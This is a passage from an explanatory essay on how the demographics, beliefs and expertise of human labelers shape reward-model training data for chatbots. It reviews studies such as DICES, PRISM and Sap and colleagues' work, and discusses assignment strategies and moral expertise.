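The conversation comes from DICES, the dataset van der Meer and colleagues used to test ways of assigning labelers. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a part of it designed for comparing groups, made up of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 Americans, aiming for equal numbers in each combination of three age groups and four ethnic groups, and dropped 19 for poor work. The remaining 104 each rated every conversation, so differences between groups can't come from raters seeing different conversations.

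Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with those from the larger part of DICES, giving 252 labelers in the United States and India and 1,340 conversations. Their statistical model accounted for differences in how strict labelers were and how bad conversations were. For most ethnic groups, ethnicity alone made no clear difference to how often labelers called a conversation unsafe, and the evidence for a gender difference was moderate.

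Combinations of traits mattered more. East Asian women were an estimated 53.5 percent less likely than White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White labelers of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating. A pool with the right numbers of women and Asian labelers could therefore still give different answers depending on whether its Asian women were East Asian or South Asian.

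Age had the clearest effect of any single trait, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. In the results, each step up in age group goes with about 35 percent fewer "safe" ratings, but in the discussion, younger labelers are more likely to call conversations unsafe. A developer therefore could not use this finding to predict how an older team would label.

Demographics also explained little more once the researchers knew who gave each rating. A model given only the identities of the labeler and the conversation accounted for about 59 percent of the variation. Adding ethnicity, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection raised this to 60 percent. A labeler's identity already captures whatever those traits contribute, so the small rise doesn't make them irrelevant. But it does mean that a developer who has someone's past labels gains little from also knowing their demographics.

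### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured participants' politics, which DICES did not, along with more specific beliefs. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism and answered questions about their attitudes to free speech, hate speech, tradition and race. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English, and five contained swearing.

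On the anti-Black posts, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs gave lower offensiveness ratings (a correlation of −0.51), as did people with more conservative politics (−0.37). Black participants' ratings averaged 3.85 out of 5 and White participants' 3.59. On a common scale, racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation in ratings between participants, politics for 14 percent, gender for 2 or 3 percent and race for 1 percent. The figure for race is low partly because only 13 percent of participants were Black.

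The strongest of these associations is less surprising given that the scale partly measures whether someone denies that racial inequality exists, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it racist. Still, the result suggests that a developer who balances a labeler pool by race and gender may leave the more important differences unbalanced.

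The second study was closer to ordinary labeling, with 173 participants, 571 posts and six people rating each post. Participants with more racist beliefs still gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with those ratings. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist. Because conservatives were not stricter or more lenient in general, the effect of a more conservative team on a reward model would depend on which posts it labels.

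### Predicting one person's answer

Several later studies tested whether demographic traits help a model predict individual labels. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used toxicity labels from 5,002 people on 22,360 comments. The basic model learned each person's labeling habits separately. A second version also had components shared by everyone of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. A third version, the control, had the same components but assigned people to groups at random.

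Real groups worked no better than random ones. For women, the three versions scored 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4 out of 100, and for men 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The "ecological fallacy" in the title is the mistake of inferring an individual's behavior from a group average. The models had already learned from an average of about 17 labels per person, so group membership could add little. The experiment therefore does not show whether demographics help predict a new labeler's answers.

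In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether labelers' demographics help a model predict their ratings. They trained Llama 3 8B on about 147,000 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who had judged texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. The safety ratings came from the 104 DICES labelers. For labelers who were not in the training data, adding their age, gender, race and education to the model's input barely improved its predictions over using the text alone.

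With familiar labelers, these traits did seem to help, though a unique identification number helped much more. The researchers found that the gains came mainly from people whose combination of traits nobody else in the test data shared. The model was using the traits to identify individuals. The traits helped little for people with common profiles, because the model would have had to learn how a group tends to answer.

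These results are consistent with real average differences between groups. Such differences can affect the totals a reward model learns from even when a person's group is nearly useless for predicting their answers. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 66 percent of another prefer response A. The best guess is A for everyone, so knowing a person's group doesn't change any predictions. But across 1,200 such pairs, a developer who asked only the second group would collect about 72 more labels for A than one who asked only the first.

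The counter-evidence is also limited because neither study tested politics, which explained more than race or gender in Sap and colleagues' first study. Neither focused on texts about the groups in question, where the 2023 team would expect group information to help more.

### Clear and contested items

Targeting a reward model's errors makes labelers' backgrounds matter more only if groups differ more on contested pairs than on clear ones. Larger differences are possible on contested pairs because more labelers are in the minority. If a group makes up 20 percent of the pool and 95 percent of all labelers choose response A, at least 75 percent of the group must have chosen it. If only 60 percent of all labelers choose A, the whole group could have chosen the other response.

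Even if belonging to a group influences labelers equally strongly on every pair, it produces wider gaps on contested pairs. If membership doubles the odds of choosing A, and half of other labelers choose A, two thirds of the group will, a gap of 17 percentage points. If 95 percent of others choose A, 97.4 percent of the group will, a gap of about 2 points. But membership may not change the odds at all, even on a contested pair. Labelers could split 60–40 over the length of an answer in every age group and ethnicity.

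*Beyond Demographics* provides the closest direct test. Orlikowski and colleagues divided their texts into those with more and less disagreement and measured how closely the model predicted the spread of ratings for each. Information about labelers improved the predictions mainly on the texts with more disagreement, and labelers' identification numbers helped most. Who labels an item therefore seems to matter more when the item is contested. But the model had used demographic traits largely to recognize individuals, so the result doesn't establish that demographic groups divide more sharply on those items.

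Homan and colleagues asked whether ethnic differences in labeling grew with the severity of harm, as rated by experts. The estimated chance that an Indigenous labeler would call a conversation unsafe was 20 percent for benign conversations and 53 percent for extreme ones. For White labelers, the two estimates differed by 11 points. Only ten labelers were Indigenous, and the evidence for South Asian and Latine labelers was weaker. Severity is also different from how contested a conversation is, because people may largely agree about both harmless and extreme conversations.

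### Preferences among chatbots in PRISM

Preference labelers rate more than safety and toxicity. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected broader preferences from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants chose their own topics, received up to four replies from different language models, and scored them. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. The researchers asked everyone to devote some conversations to personal values and some to controversial subjects.

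Identity somewhat influenced what people discussed. Of the associations between traits and topics, 11 percent were statistically significant, at a threshold that chance would pass about 1 percent of the time. Women and non-binary people talked about gender more than men did, and older people talked more about elections and travel. But most topics drew a mix of people. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when they discussed the same subject.

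Model rankings also changed with the group of participants. One model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and another rose seven among those from Africa. Random panels of 100 people also produced very different rankings, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Larger representative panels generally chose models that suited the population better. In the American sample, the population as a whole rated the models chosen by panels of 100 White people at least as highly as those chosen by representative panels, but non-White participants rated them lower.

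Recruiting labelers more widely can change which model wins, but people will still disagree about which is best. Even the most popular model had only a 45 percent chance of being a participant's favorite among the four shown, compared with 25 percent if people had chosen at random.

### Training on one group's ratings

Differences in labels affect users only if they carry through to the trained model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated the answers in five exchanges from a pool of 1,761, on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. All the exchanges were on gender-related subjects, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering.

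Men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe changes in odds. If half of women chose a rating above some point on the toxicity scale, 18 percent lower odds for men would mean that 45 percent of men did.

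People within each group still disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, chance-corrected agreement was 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men, and it ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 across the political and ethnic groups.

Labelers' backgrounds modestly changed the trained models' answers. The researchers trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Training on liberal participants' ratings raised emotional awareness by about 5 points compared with training on conservative participants' ratings, and the difference was similar for White participants' ratings compared with Black participants'.

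GPT-4o mini scored the trained models' answers, so the improvements are by its standard. Its scores matched human experts' judgments 85 percent of the time. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants had. If the two groups understand emotional awareness differently, the model trained on Black participants' ratings may serve them better than its lower score suggests.

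The way Ali and colleagues handled disagreement had a larger effect than the gender of the raters:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority rating | 15.8 |
| One rating picked for each answer | 14.6 |
| Only answers with identical ratings | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many examples as keeping one per answer, which might explain part of its advantage. The number of examples can't explain why averages did so much better than majority ratings, since both methods leave one rating per answer. The last method had little data because people gave identical ratings to only about 15 percent of the answers.

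Ali and colleagues found that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity, as measured by one AI judge. Their conclusion that inclusive methods make models safer is broader than this result supports. They did not ask the people whose minority ratings were kept whether they preferred the resulting models.

### Reward models and the groups they match

Ali and colleagues trained their models without a separate reward model, but *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined finished reward models. It compared the responses they favor on controversial subjects with the opinions of different groups. The models matched several demographic groups poorly, and prompting them to adopt a group's viewpoint was not enough to correct this. Sap and colleagues had found hints of a similar mismatch in PerspectiveAPI, a commercial system that scores toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more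 closely with the judgments of people high in racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people low in them (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

Averages can hide biases that run in opposite directions. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), leading reward models favor text that goes against stereotypes of race and religion, but they also favor text that fits stereotypes of gender and profession. These biases cancel out, so the overall bias score is close to zero.

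A reward model's bias can come from sources other than its labelers. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested a model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which its developers built with targeted human labels. The model gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. This bias may reflect the labelers' preferences, the AI judges that extended their labels, or the underlying language model's pretraining text, and nobody can trace it without records of who labeled what.

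### How many labelers it takes to include a group

If a group makes up a share g of the labeler pool and a developer assigns n labelers to a pair at random, the chance that none of them belongs to the group is (1 − g)ⁿ. For a group that makes up 20 percent of the pool and five labelers per pair, that chance is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The developer needs 14 labelers per pair for a 95 percent chance of including at least one member of the group.

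| Group's share of the pool | No member among 1 labeler | Among 3 | Among 5 | Labelers needed for a 95% chance of a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 59 |

If each pair gets one label from a randomly assigned labeler, a group that makes up 20 percent of labelers will label only about one pair in five. That may not matter much for the reward model, which learns from the whole collection. Across 1,200 contested pairs, the group would provide about 240 labels, and the total would rarely differ from this by more than 30. The group's small share matters more when the developer wants to know how people divide on a particular pair, or uses a majority vote. With five labelers per pair, the group would hold a majority on only 6 percent of pairs.

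Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, show how easily a diverse pool of labelers can produce narrow panels. They recruited 20 Malaysians to cover Malay, Chinese, Indian and indigenous communities, then assigned three people at random to each prompt, so every panel left out at least one community.

A single rater from a group also may not represent the group's majority view. The researchers cite a 2024 survey in which 73 percent of young Malay respondents supported continued privileges for Malays and indigenous people. One of those respondents, chosen at random, would have had a 27 percent chance of not expressing that view. Homan and colleagues therefore recommend having more people rate each item, even if each person has to rate fewer items.

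### A balanced pool and an unbalanced queue

A developer can recruit a pool of labelers that matches the population and still have a group underrepresented in the queue's labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, 3,000 of them contested, a group might supply 20 percent of all labels but label 24 percent of the clear pairs and 10 percent of the contested ones, perhaps because its members avoid upsetting subjects or the developer assigns those subjects to others. If the same pattern holds in the queue of 350 clear and 1,200 contested pairs, the group will provide only 13 percent of the new labels.

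Relabeling can reduce a group's share of the labels even when assignment is random. Suppose members of the group side with the minority on 60 percent of contested pairs and everyone else does so on 35 percent, which gives the same 60–40 split overall. The group supplies 600 of the original 3,000 labels on contested pairs, and 360 of those favor the minority's response. If the reward model always predicts the majority's choice, the conflict rule sends every minority label back for relabeling, which replaces 60 percent of the group's labels but only 35 percent of everyone else's.

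The group supplies 240 of the 1,200 fresh labels, its fair share. With the 240 old labels that survived, it now has 480 of the 3,000 labels, so its share has fallen from 20 to 16 percent, even though the developer would see a balanced pool at both stages. With a smaller difference of opinion, 45 percent against about 39, its share would fall only to 19 percent.

Nobody appears to have measured such a shift in a real queue. Ali and colleagues measured how the composition of labelers affects a trained model, but they used ratings that no targeting rule had selected. Surveys of labels have measured average group differences, mostly in safety and toxicity. The claim that these differences are larger on the pairs that targeting selects is an inference, supported by arithmetic and by indirect results on texts with more disagreement. Whether targeting selects contested pairs at all depends on the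 rule. To test every step from targeting to the trained model, a developer would have to record who labeled each pair before and after targeting, then train one reward model on each set of labels.

### Random, stratified and topic-based assignment

Randomly assigning labelers is simple and, over many pairs, keeps each group's share of the labels close to its share of the pool. But similar pairs can receive inconsistent labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences containing the same phrase, each judged by a different set of people. One majority finds the phrase offensive and the other doesn't, so a model trained on the majority labels learns from contradictory examples even though every labeler was consistent.

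Stratified assignment reserves places for particular groups. In their second study, Sap and colleagues gave every post to two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black participants. This guarantees that every group labels every item, which random assignment would do only with much larger panels. It also requires the developer to know labelers' traits, which people may not want to disclose, and each added trait leaves fewer labelers in each group. Dividing the 104 DICES labelers by three age groups, four ethnic groups and two genders gives 24 combinations, with an average of about four people in each.

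Members of small groups may also have to label more pairs. If a group makes up 10 percent of the pool but supplies one of the five labelers for every pair, its members label twice as many pairs as they would under random assignment. They can still be outvoted four to one on every pair unless the developer gives their answers more weight when combining labels.

Topic-based assignment sends each pair to the people its subject most concerns. This makes sense where differences between groups depend on the subject, as they did in Sap and colleagues' studies. Davani and colleagues add that people with relevant experience are scarce on general labeling platforms and lose majority votes there. But people who share an identity don't always answer differently from others. Sap and colleagues expected White participants to find African American English more offensive than Black participants did, and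 found no significant difference. Sending posts in African American English only to Black labelers would probably have changed the average rating little, while doing the same with anti-Black posts would have raised the average by a fraction of a point.

Topics also rarely concern only one group. In PRISM, people of many backgrounds raised the same subjects, and both believers and unbelievers read a model's answers about religion. A developer who sends all such pairs to believers lets them decide for everyone. Stratifying labelers within the topic would have both groups label each pair, but this would take several labels where targeting was supposed to need only one.

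## When expertise should decide

Sending questions about drug interactions only to pharmacists is easier to defend than sending questions about God only to believers, because a pharmacist is more likely to be right and other people can check the answer. But in many pairs, the better response also depends on something nobody can look up, such as how blunt an answer should be. It is less clear who the experts on that are, or whether any exist.

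### Checking facts with people and an AI judge

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how to split fact-checking between people and an AI judge. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from a chatbot's answers to real users was accurate. The judge, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained for this task, broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded runs with formatting faults, and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that reached this verdict as the judge's confidence.

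The judge was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences. The 475 paid raters, recruited through Prolific, were right 75.1 percent of the time individually and 80.6 percent by majority vote, with five or six votes per sentence. (The appendix gives 84.7 percent for the majority, which is still below the judge's figure.) But on the 280 sentences where the judge's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the majority was right 71.3 percent of the time and the judge 60.5 percent. Using the human answers for those 280 sentences and the judge's for the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy.

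The method labeled about 30 more sentences correctly than the judge alone. It could do so because people and the judge partly make mistakes on different sentences. On the 280 sentences, the judge's accuracy was 27 points below its overall figure, while the majority's was only 9 points below its own. The researchers chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. Like RLTHF, the method sends people the cases an AI judge seems likely to get wrong, but it relies on the judge's own confidence, so it misses mistakes the judge makes with high confidence.

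Jain and colleagues then showed nine groups of people different parts of the judge's work on these low-confidence sentences, while a tenth group worked unaided. Individuals in the unaided group were right 67.3 percent of the time. Those who saw only the judge's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3 percent of the time, and no other kind of help made a significant difference.

When the judge's verdicts were right, showing people its reasoning and verdicts raised their accuracy from about 71 to 86 percent. When the verdicts were wrong, accuracy fell from about 61 percent to roughly 45, an estimate based on people's overall score. The judge was wrong on four in ten of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly canceled out. People were following the judge on sentences they would have judged better alone, which the researchers call over-reliance. People shown quotations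 without a verdict had to draw their own conclusions, and they did no worse when the judge was wrong.

Overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent with majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. Practice may explain some of that, because the researchers opened this round to everyone who had taken part before. In a later round, unaided people judged 74 percent of the low-confidence sentences correctly, roughly the accuracy people had earlier reached only with the quotations. The quotations no longer helped, presumably because practiced participants could find good evidence themselves. Seeing the judge's full output, including its confidence, now lowered their accuracy to 70 percent.

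None of these people were specialists. The researchers had screened them for general competence, not skill at checking facts, so the study can't show how much a doctor or a lawyer would add. Offering to double people's hourly pay if they were at least 80 percent accurate didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy.

All of these percentages also depend on each sentence's gold label, which was the majority judgment of three raters trained in fact-checking. That is a sensible standard for a sentence such as "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." But participants also had to treat an opinion or recommendation as accurate if it was "reasonable and widely held", so a rater scores well on those sentences by knowing what most people think.

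Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no good way to get gold labels for moral reasoning. Without such labels, nobody could have calculated whether people or the judge did better, chosen a cutoff, or told whether seeing a verdict informed people or merely swayed them.

### The argument for moral experts

If some people answer moral questions better than others, a developer might still have reason to send them the contested pairs. Singer (1972), in *Moral Experts*, defended the possibility of such people against the prevailing view among philosophers of his time. His argument runs roughly as follows:

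1. Some moral views are better founded than others.
2. Where a society's norms are flawed, or it has no agreed norms, a person who wants to act well has to work out what to do.
3. That takes relevant information, a way of combining it with one's moral views, and care to avoid bias.
4. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments, and has ample time, will reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who doesn't.
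5. Moral expertise is therefore possible.

The second premise describes hard cases well. In Singer's example, a wealthy man overpays you, and you must choose between honestly telling him and charitably giving the money to famine relief. The fourth premise combines two different advantages, though. Familiarity with moral arguments takes years to acquire, but more time and better information, which Singer also counts as expertise, are working conditions that a developer can give any labeler.

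The philosopher Sarah McGrath accepts that moral experts may exist but denies that anyone can currently identify them. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) sets out her reasoning. If two people disagree about a moral question, and neither has more reason to suspect the other of error than themselves, then neither knows the answer. People also disagree about evolution, but there they can appeal to a consensus of experts. In ethics, McGrath argues, there is no independent and uncontroversial check on who gets things right (what a developer would call a gold label), and philosophers still disagree after long study. An ethicist therefore has no better claim to be believed than a layperson.

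*McGrath on Moral Knowledge* (King 2011) helped expose a gap in McGrath's argument. Opponents of slavery had good reason to think that money from the slave trade had distorted the moral judgment of slavery's defenders, and McGrath came to agree. Likewise, a developer who can't certify moral experts may still have grounds to discount a labeler who has the facts wrong or has a financial stake in the answer.

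Sherman adds that treating everyone as equally credible has uncomfortable results. If enough people around the world disagreed that women should have equal rights, he would have to become less sure of it. If a developer counts all labelers equally, whichever majority happens to be in the labeler pool decides the contested pairs.

Archard (2011), in *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts*, denies that philosophers are moral experts, because their theories rest on a common-sense morality that other people have too. He rejects two other reasons for doubting their expertise, that philosophers disagree and that experts are hard to identify. He also appeals to personal autonomy and democracy, which would count against letting ethicists decide for others even if their answers were better. Gordon (2014) claims to refute the main argument, the one from common-sense morality,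 in a reply titled *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*

A more modest kind of expertise survives most of these objections. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes "strong" moral experts, whose moral beliefs are more reliably true, from "weak" ones, who are good at working out what a moral theory implies. His case for philosophers depends only on weak expertise.

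In *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) describes his argument that two common beliefs conflict. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn someone who declines to save a distant child's life at a similar cost. Singer accepts that a person could resolve the conflict by giving up either belief. An ethicist can likewise show labelers what a choice would commit them to, but the labelers still have to make it.

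Looking for strong experts is also circular. Cholbi, another philosopher, argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on which moral theory is true. A developer who hires ethicists for their sound judgment has therefore already taken a position on what sound judgment is.

### Philosophers and the order of questions

If philosophers judge moral cases better than other people, irrelevant details should influence them less. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as it affected other people. They gave philosophers a better chance to resist such influences in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other fields.

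Participants judged two versions of the trolley problem, a puzzle most philosophers know well, in which someone kills one person to save five from a runaway railway car. In one version, the person flips a switch that diverts the car onto a sidetrack, where it kills someone. In the other, the person pushes a hiker into the car's path or drops someone there through a trapdoor. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26 percent rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they saw the switch version first, compared with 56 percent when they saw it second. Among the other philosophers, the share rose from 42 to 52 percent, though the difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

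Wording mattered even more. Participants chose between a program that would certainly save some of the people in danger and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the question was about how many would die, but only 32 percent did when it was about how many would be saved, with the same odds. The figures for the other academics were 83 and 43 percent. Asking people to consider other ways of describing the case, and making them wait 15 seconds before answering, did not reduce the effect.

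Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found a hint that ethicists are less affected by framing than laypeople. Across five kinds of framing, the overall effect was somewhat smaller for ethicists, but not significantly so. In one case, laypeople were more willing to divert a shark when the question mentioned the five swimmers this would save than when it mentioned the fisherman it would kill. Ethicists showed no significant shift. Wiegmann later acknowledged that the laypeople's shift would not be significant after correcting for the number of tests.

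These experiments don't refute Singer, because the expert he describes has ample time and gathers information. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants typically answered a short puzzle in under two minutes, with nothing to look up. But labelers work in similar conditions. An ethicist who compares chatbot responses all day may be as sensitive to order and wording as anyone else.

### Four kinds of expertise

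At least four kinds of expertise can be relevant to a contested pair, and a person who has one may lack the others.

| Kind of expertise | What it helps decide | How a developer can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | Whether a drug dose or a filing deadline is correct | Questions with known answers |
| Skill in applying a policy | Whether a response breaks a written rule | Cases the rule's authors have already decided |
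| Lived experience of a harm | What a phrase means to the people it targets | Partly, by asking others with the same experience |
| Moral judgment | How much one value should count against another | No agreed test |

Priaulx, Weinel and Wrigley (2014), in *Rethinking Moral Expertise*, argue that confusion about what expertise is has slowed the debate over moral experts. Their account is based on tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice and can't fully put into words. This account fits the middle rows of the table well. A content moderator, or someone who grew up hearing a particular insult, may recognize a hostile post that no instruction would have covered, but recognizing it doesn't settle whether a chatbot should refuse to translate the post.

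### Experts and crowds on hate speech

Researchers have often compared experts with crowdworkers on hate speech, but they have used "expert" for very different people. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) lists feminist and anti-racism activists, content moderators, doctoral students in linguistics and specialists in language processing. It also cites Zeerak Waseem's 2016 finding that crowdworkers agreed with one another less than experts did. Crowdworkers also seemed more likely to call a post hate speech, perhaps because untrained people look for offensive keywords. The experts' higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean that training had made them more accurate, since activists with similar politics might agree on disputed posts anyway.

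In a more recent study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabeled 120 TikTok items as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd on 96.3 percent of the 81 items where the crowd was unanimous, but with its majority on only 71.8 percent of the 39 where it was split. On those 39, the expert gave the same answer as about 60 percent of the individual labelers, which suggests that the typical majority was about three to one. If so, an ordinary labeler sided with the majority about as often as the expert did.

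This is a small sample with one expert, but it illustrates the difficulty of using experts to settle contested items. The expert confirmed the crowd's answers where the crowd had little doubt. On the divided items, the expert may have been correcting the crowd's mistakes or adding one more opinion, and we can't tell which from the labels.

Researchers who treat the expert's answer as a gold label assume that a worker who disagrees with it is wrong. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) scored crowdworkers' labels on misogynistic tweets by how well they matched expert labels, and found that this measure of accuracy depended on workers' political leaning. As in screening, a low score may reflect a mistake or just a difference of opinion with the experts.

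Experts sometimes disagree even when they are applying a written law. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), three experts, one of them a doctoral candidate in criminal law, judged whether posts were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and British law. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement averaged 0.19 under Greek law. The two who agreed most reached 0.59 under Italian law and 0.61 under British law. On one tweet, an expert disagreed with the others after considering its timing, the political climate and an implied reference to the wall on the US–Mexico border.

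Ten law students reached a higher agreement, 0.623, in *Towards Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (2023), working from a document with legal definitions and examples. The two studies used different posts and laws, so they don't show which group was more skilled, but they suggest that the rule and the guidance matter as well as the person's training.

Discussion also raises agreement. For *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023), researchers recruited eight people who knew Myanmar's politics and society but were not necessarily experts on hate speech. They worked in pairs and discussed their disagreements between rounds of training. By the fourth round, average agreement within pairs had risen from 68.75 to 93 percent. The researchers point out that high percentages are easy to reach when hate speech is rare. If one person finds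 a single hateful post in a hundred and the other finds none, they agree on 99 percent of the posts but disagree on the only one either of them marked as hateful. Discussion can help people notice their own mistakes, but it can also lead them to adopt a partner's view.

### From generalists to specialists

AI developers are now paying for more specialized labelers, mainly because they want models that can do professional work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) describes the change in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their New Job Is Teaching AI to Replace Them"). Companies such as Scale AI and Surge AI had employed thousands of people to write model answers and rate chatbot responses. By 2025, many in the industry worried that training on such ratings produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software was an exception, because a computer can test whether code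 runs. Nobody has such a test for financial analyses or advertisements, so AI companies began paying professionals to write detailed criteria for judging them.

Mercor, founded in 2023 as a recruitment platform, is one of the main suppliers. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform every week. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, up 70 percent from a year earlier, and about 91 percent of it came from companies that build AI models. 茄子 (2026) relays these figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* from a financial document obtained by The Information. 茄子 also writes that the people evaluating models' answers include lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates.

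The new workers are not a representative sample of their professions. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes corporate professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who label in their spare hours, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Earlier labelers often had degrees too, but companies now increasingly choose people for their occupation, and the ones available are those who need or want extra money.

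Specialists also don't always work on their specialty. Phoenix follows a woman, under the name Katya, who had lost content marketing work to AI. Her first Mercor project, writing questions, ideal answers and grading criteria, ended within days. In her next job, she judged how well a chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate in conversations with users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians and Vietnamese practicing English. Her writing experience was relevant to the English, but it was little help in judging what tone a learner in Vietnam would find encouraging.

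Written criteria also change who has discretion. A professional who writes the criterion "states the risk as a number" decides how every response it covers is judged, while a labeler who picks a response decides only one pair. Written criteria may therefore leave fewer people in charge of more cases, but other people can read a criterion and object to it, whereas a label comes without reasons.

Developers haven't disclosed how often they send contested preference pairs to specialists. If they do it more, it will most affect pairs that mix facts and values, because developers have a good reason to want a specialist to judge the facts, but the specialist's label also decides the question of values.

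### A frightened patient

Suppose a user writes that a scan found a small spot on her lung, that her doctor wants another scan in six months, and that she can't sleep. She asks whether it is cancer. Response A tells her that spots like this are usually harmless and that a six-month wait is normal. Response B puts the chance of cancer at 2 percent, explains what would happen if the spot grew, and lists symptoms for which she should see the doctor sooner.

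A doctor can check whether 2 percent is right for a spot of that size and whether leaving out the symptoms could harm the patient. Someone who knows the developer's medical policy can tell whether either response amounts to a diagnosis. People who have waited for a second scan know whether "usually harmless" sounds comforting or evasive. The remaining question is how to weigh accuracy and detail against reassurance.

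A simple calculation separates that question from the others. Suppose everyone agrees to score response A at 7 out of 10 for accuracy and completeness and 9 for reassurance, and response B at 9 and 5. A labeler who gives accuracy a weight of w, and reassurance the remaining 1 − w, prefers B when

9w + 5(1 − w) > 7w + 9(1 − w),

which simplifies to w > 2/3. Now suppose a doctor points out that one of the missing symptoms is urgent, and A's score for accuracy drops to 3. The threshold falls to 0.4, so a labeler who weighs the two equally switches from A to B. The doctor's knowledge has changed the answer for that labeler. A labeler with a weight of 0.3 still prefers A, without having misunderstood anything about lungs.

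Doctors can also disagree in this way. With the original scores, a doctor whose weight is 0.6 picks A and one whose weight is 0.7 picks B, even though they agree on every medical fact. Both would pass a screening test on medical knowledge. If 70 percent of doctors had a weight above two thirds but only 40 percent of patients did, sending such pairs to doctors instead of patients would raise B's expected share of labels from 40 to 70 percent. The developer might mistake this for an improvement in medical accuracy. Nobody seems to have measured whether doctors and patients differ like this when they compare chatbot responses.

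An ethicist could help by testing how far a labeler's reasons extend. If a labeler prefers response A because it omits a risk figure that would frighten the user, the ethicist could ask whether they would still omit the figure if the risk were 30 percent. If they wouldn't, their view depends on the size of the risk, and they can write that into a criterion.

The developer could also divide the work. Doctors would score or correct the responses for accuracy, and a broader group, including people who have been patients, would then choose between responses the doctors had approved. This takes at least two people per pair, and it can't separate facts from values completely, because a doctor who marks a response as incomplete is already judging what a frightened patient needs to know.

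## What standing a labeler's answer has

A doctor who marks a dose as wrong gives the developer a reason to believe it is wrong. It is less clear what the developer gains when a patient picks the gentler of two accurate responses, because the patient may have guessed what the company wants, reported what patients like, or voted on how chatbots should talk to frightened people.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for a labeler's answer. It can copy the designers' judgment (extension), inform them about some fact (evidence), or settle the matter because the labeler has the right to decide it (authority). Developers rarely say which role they intend, although it affects whom they should hire and whether they may throw out an answer they dislike.

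### Three roles for a label

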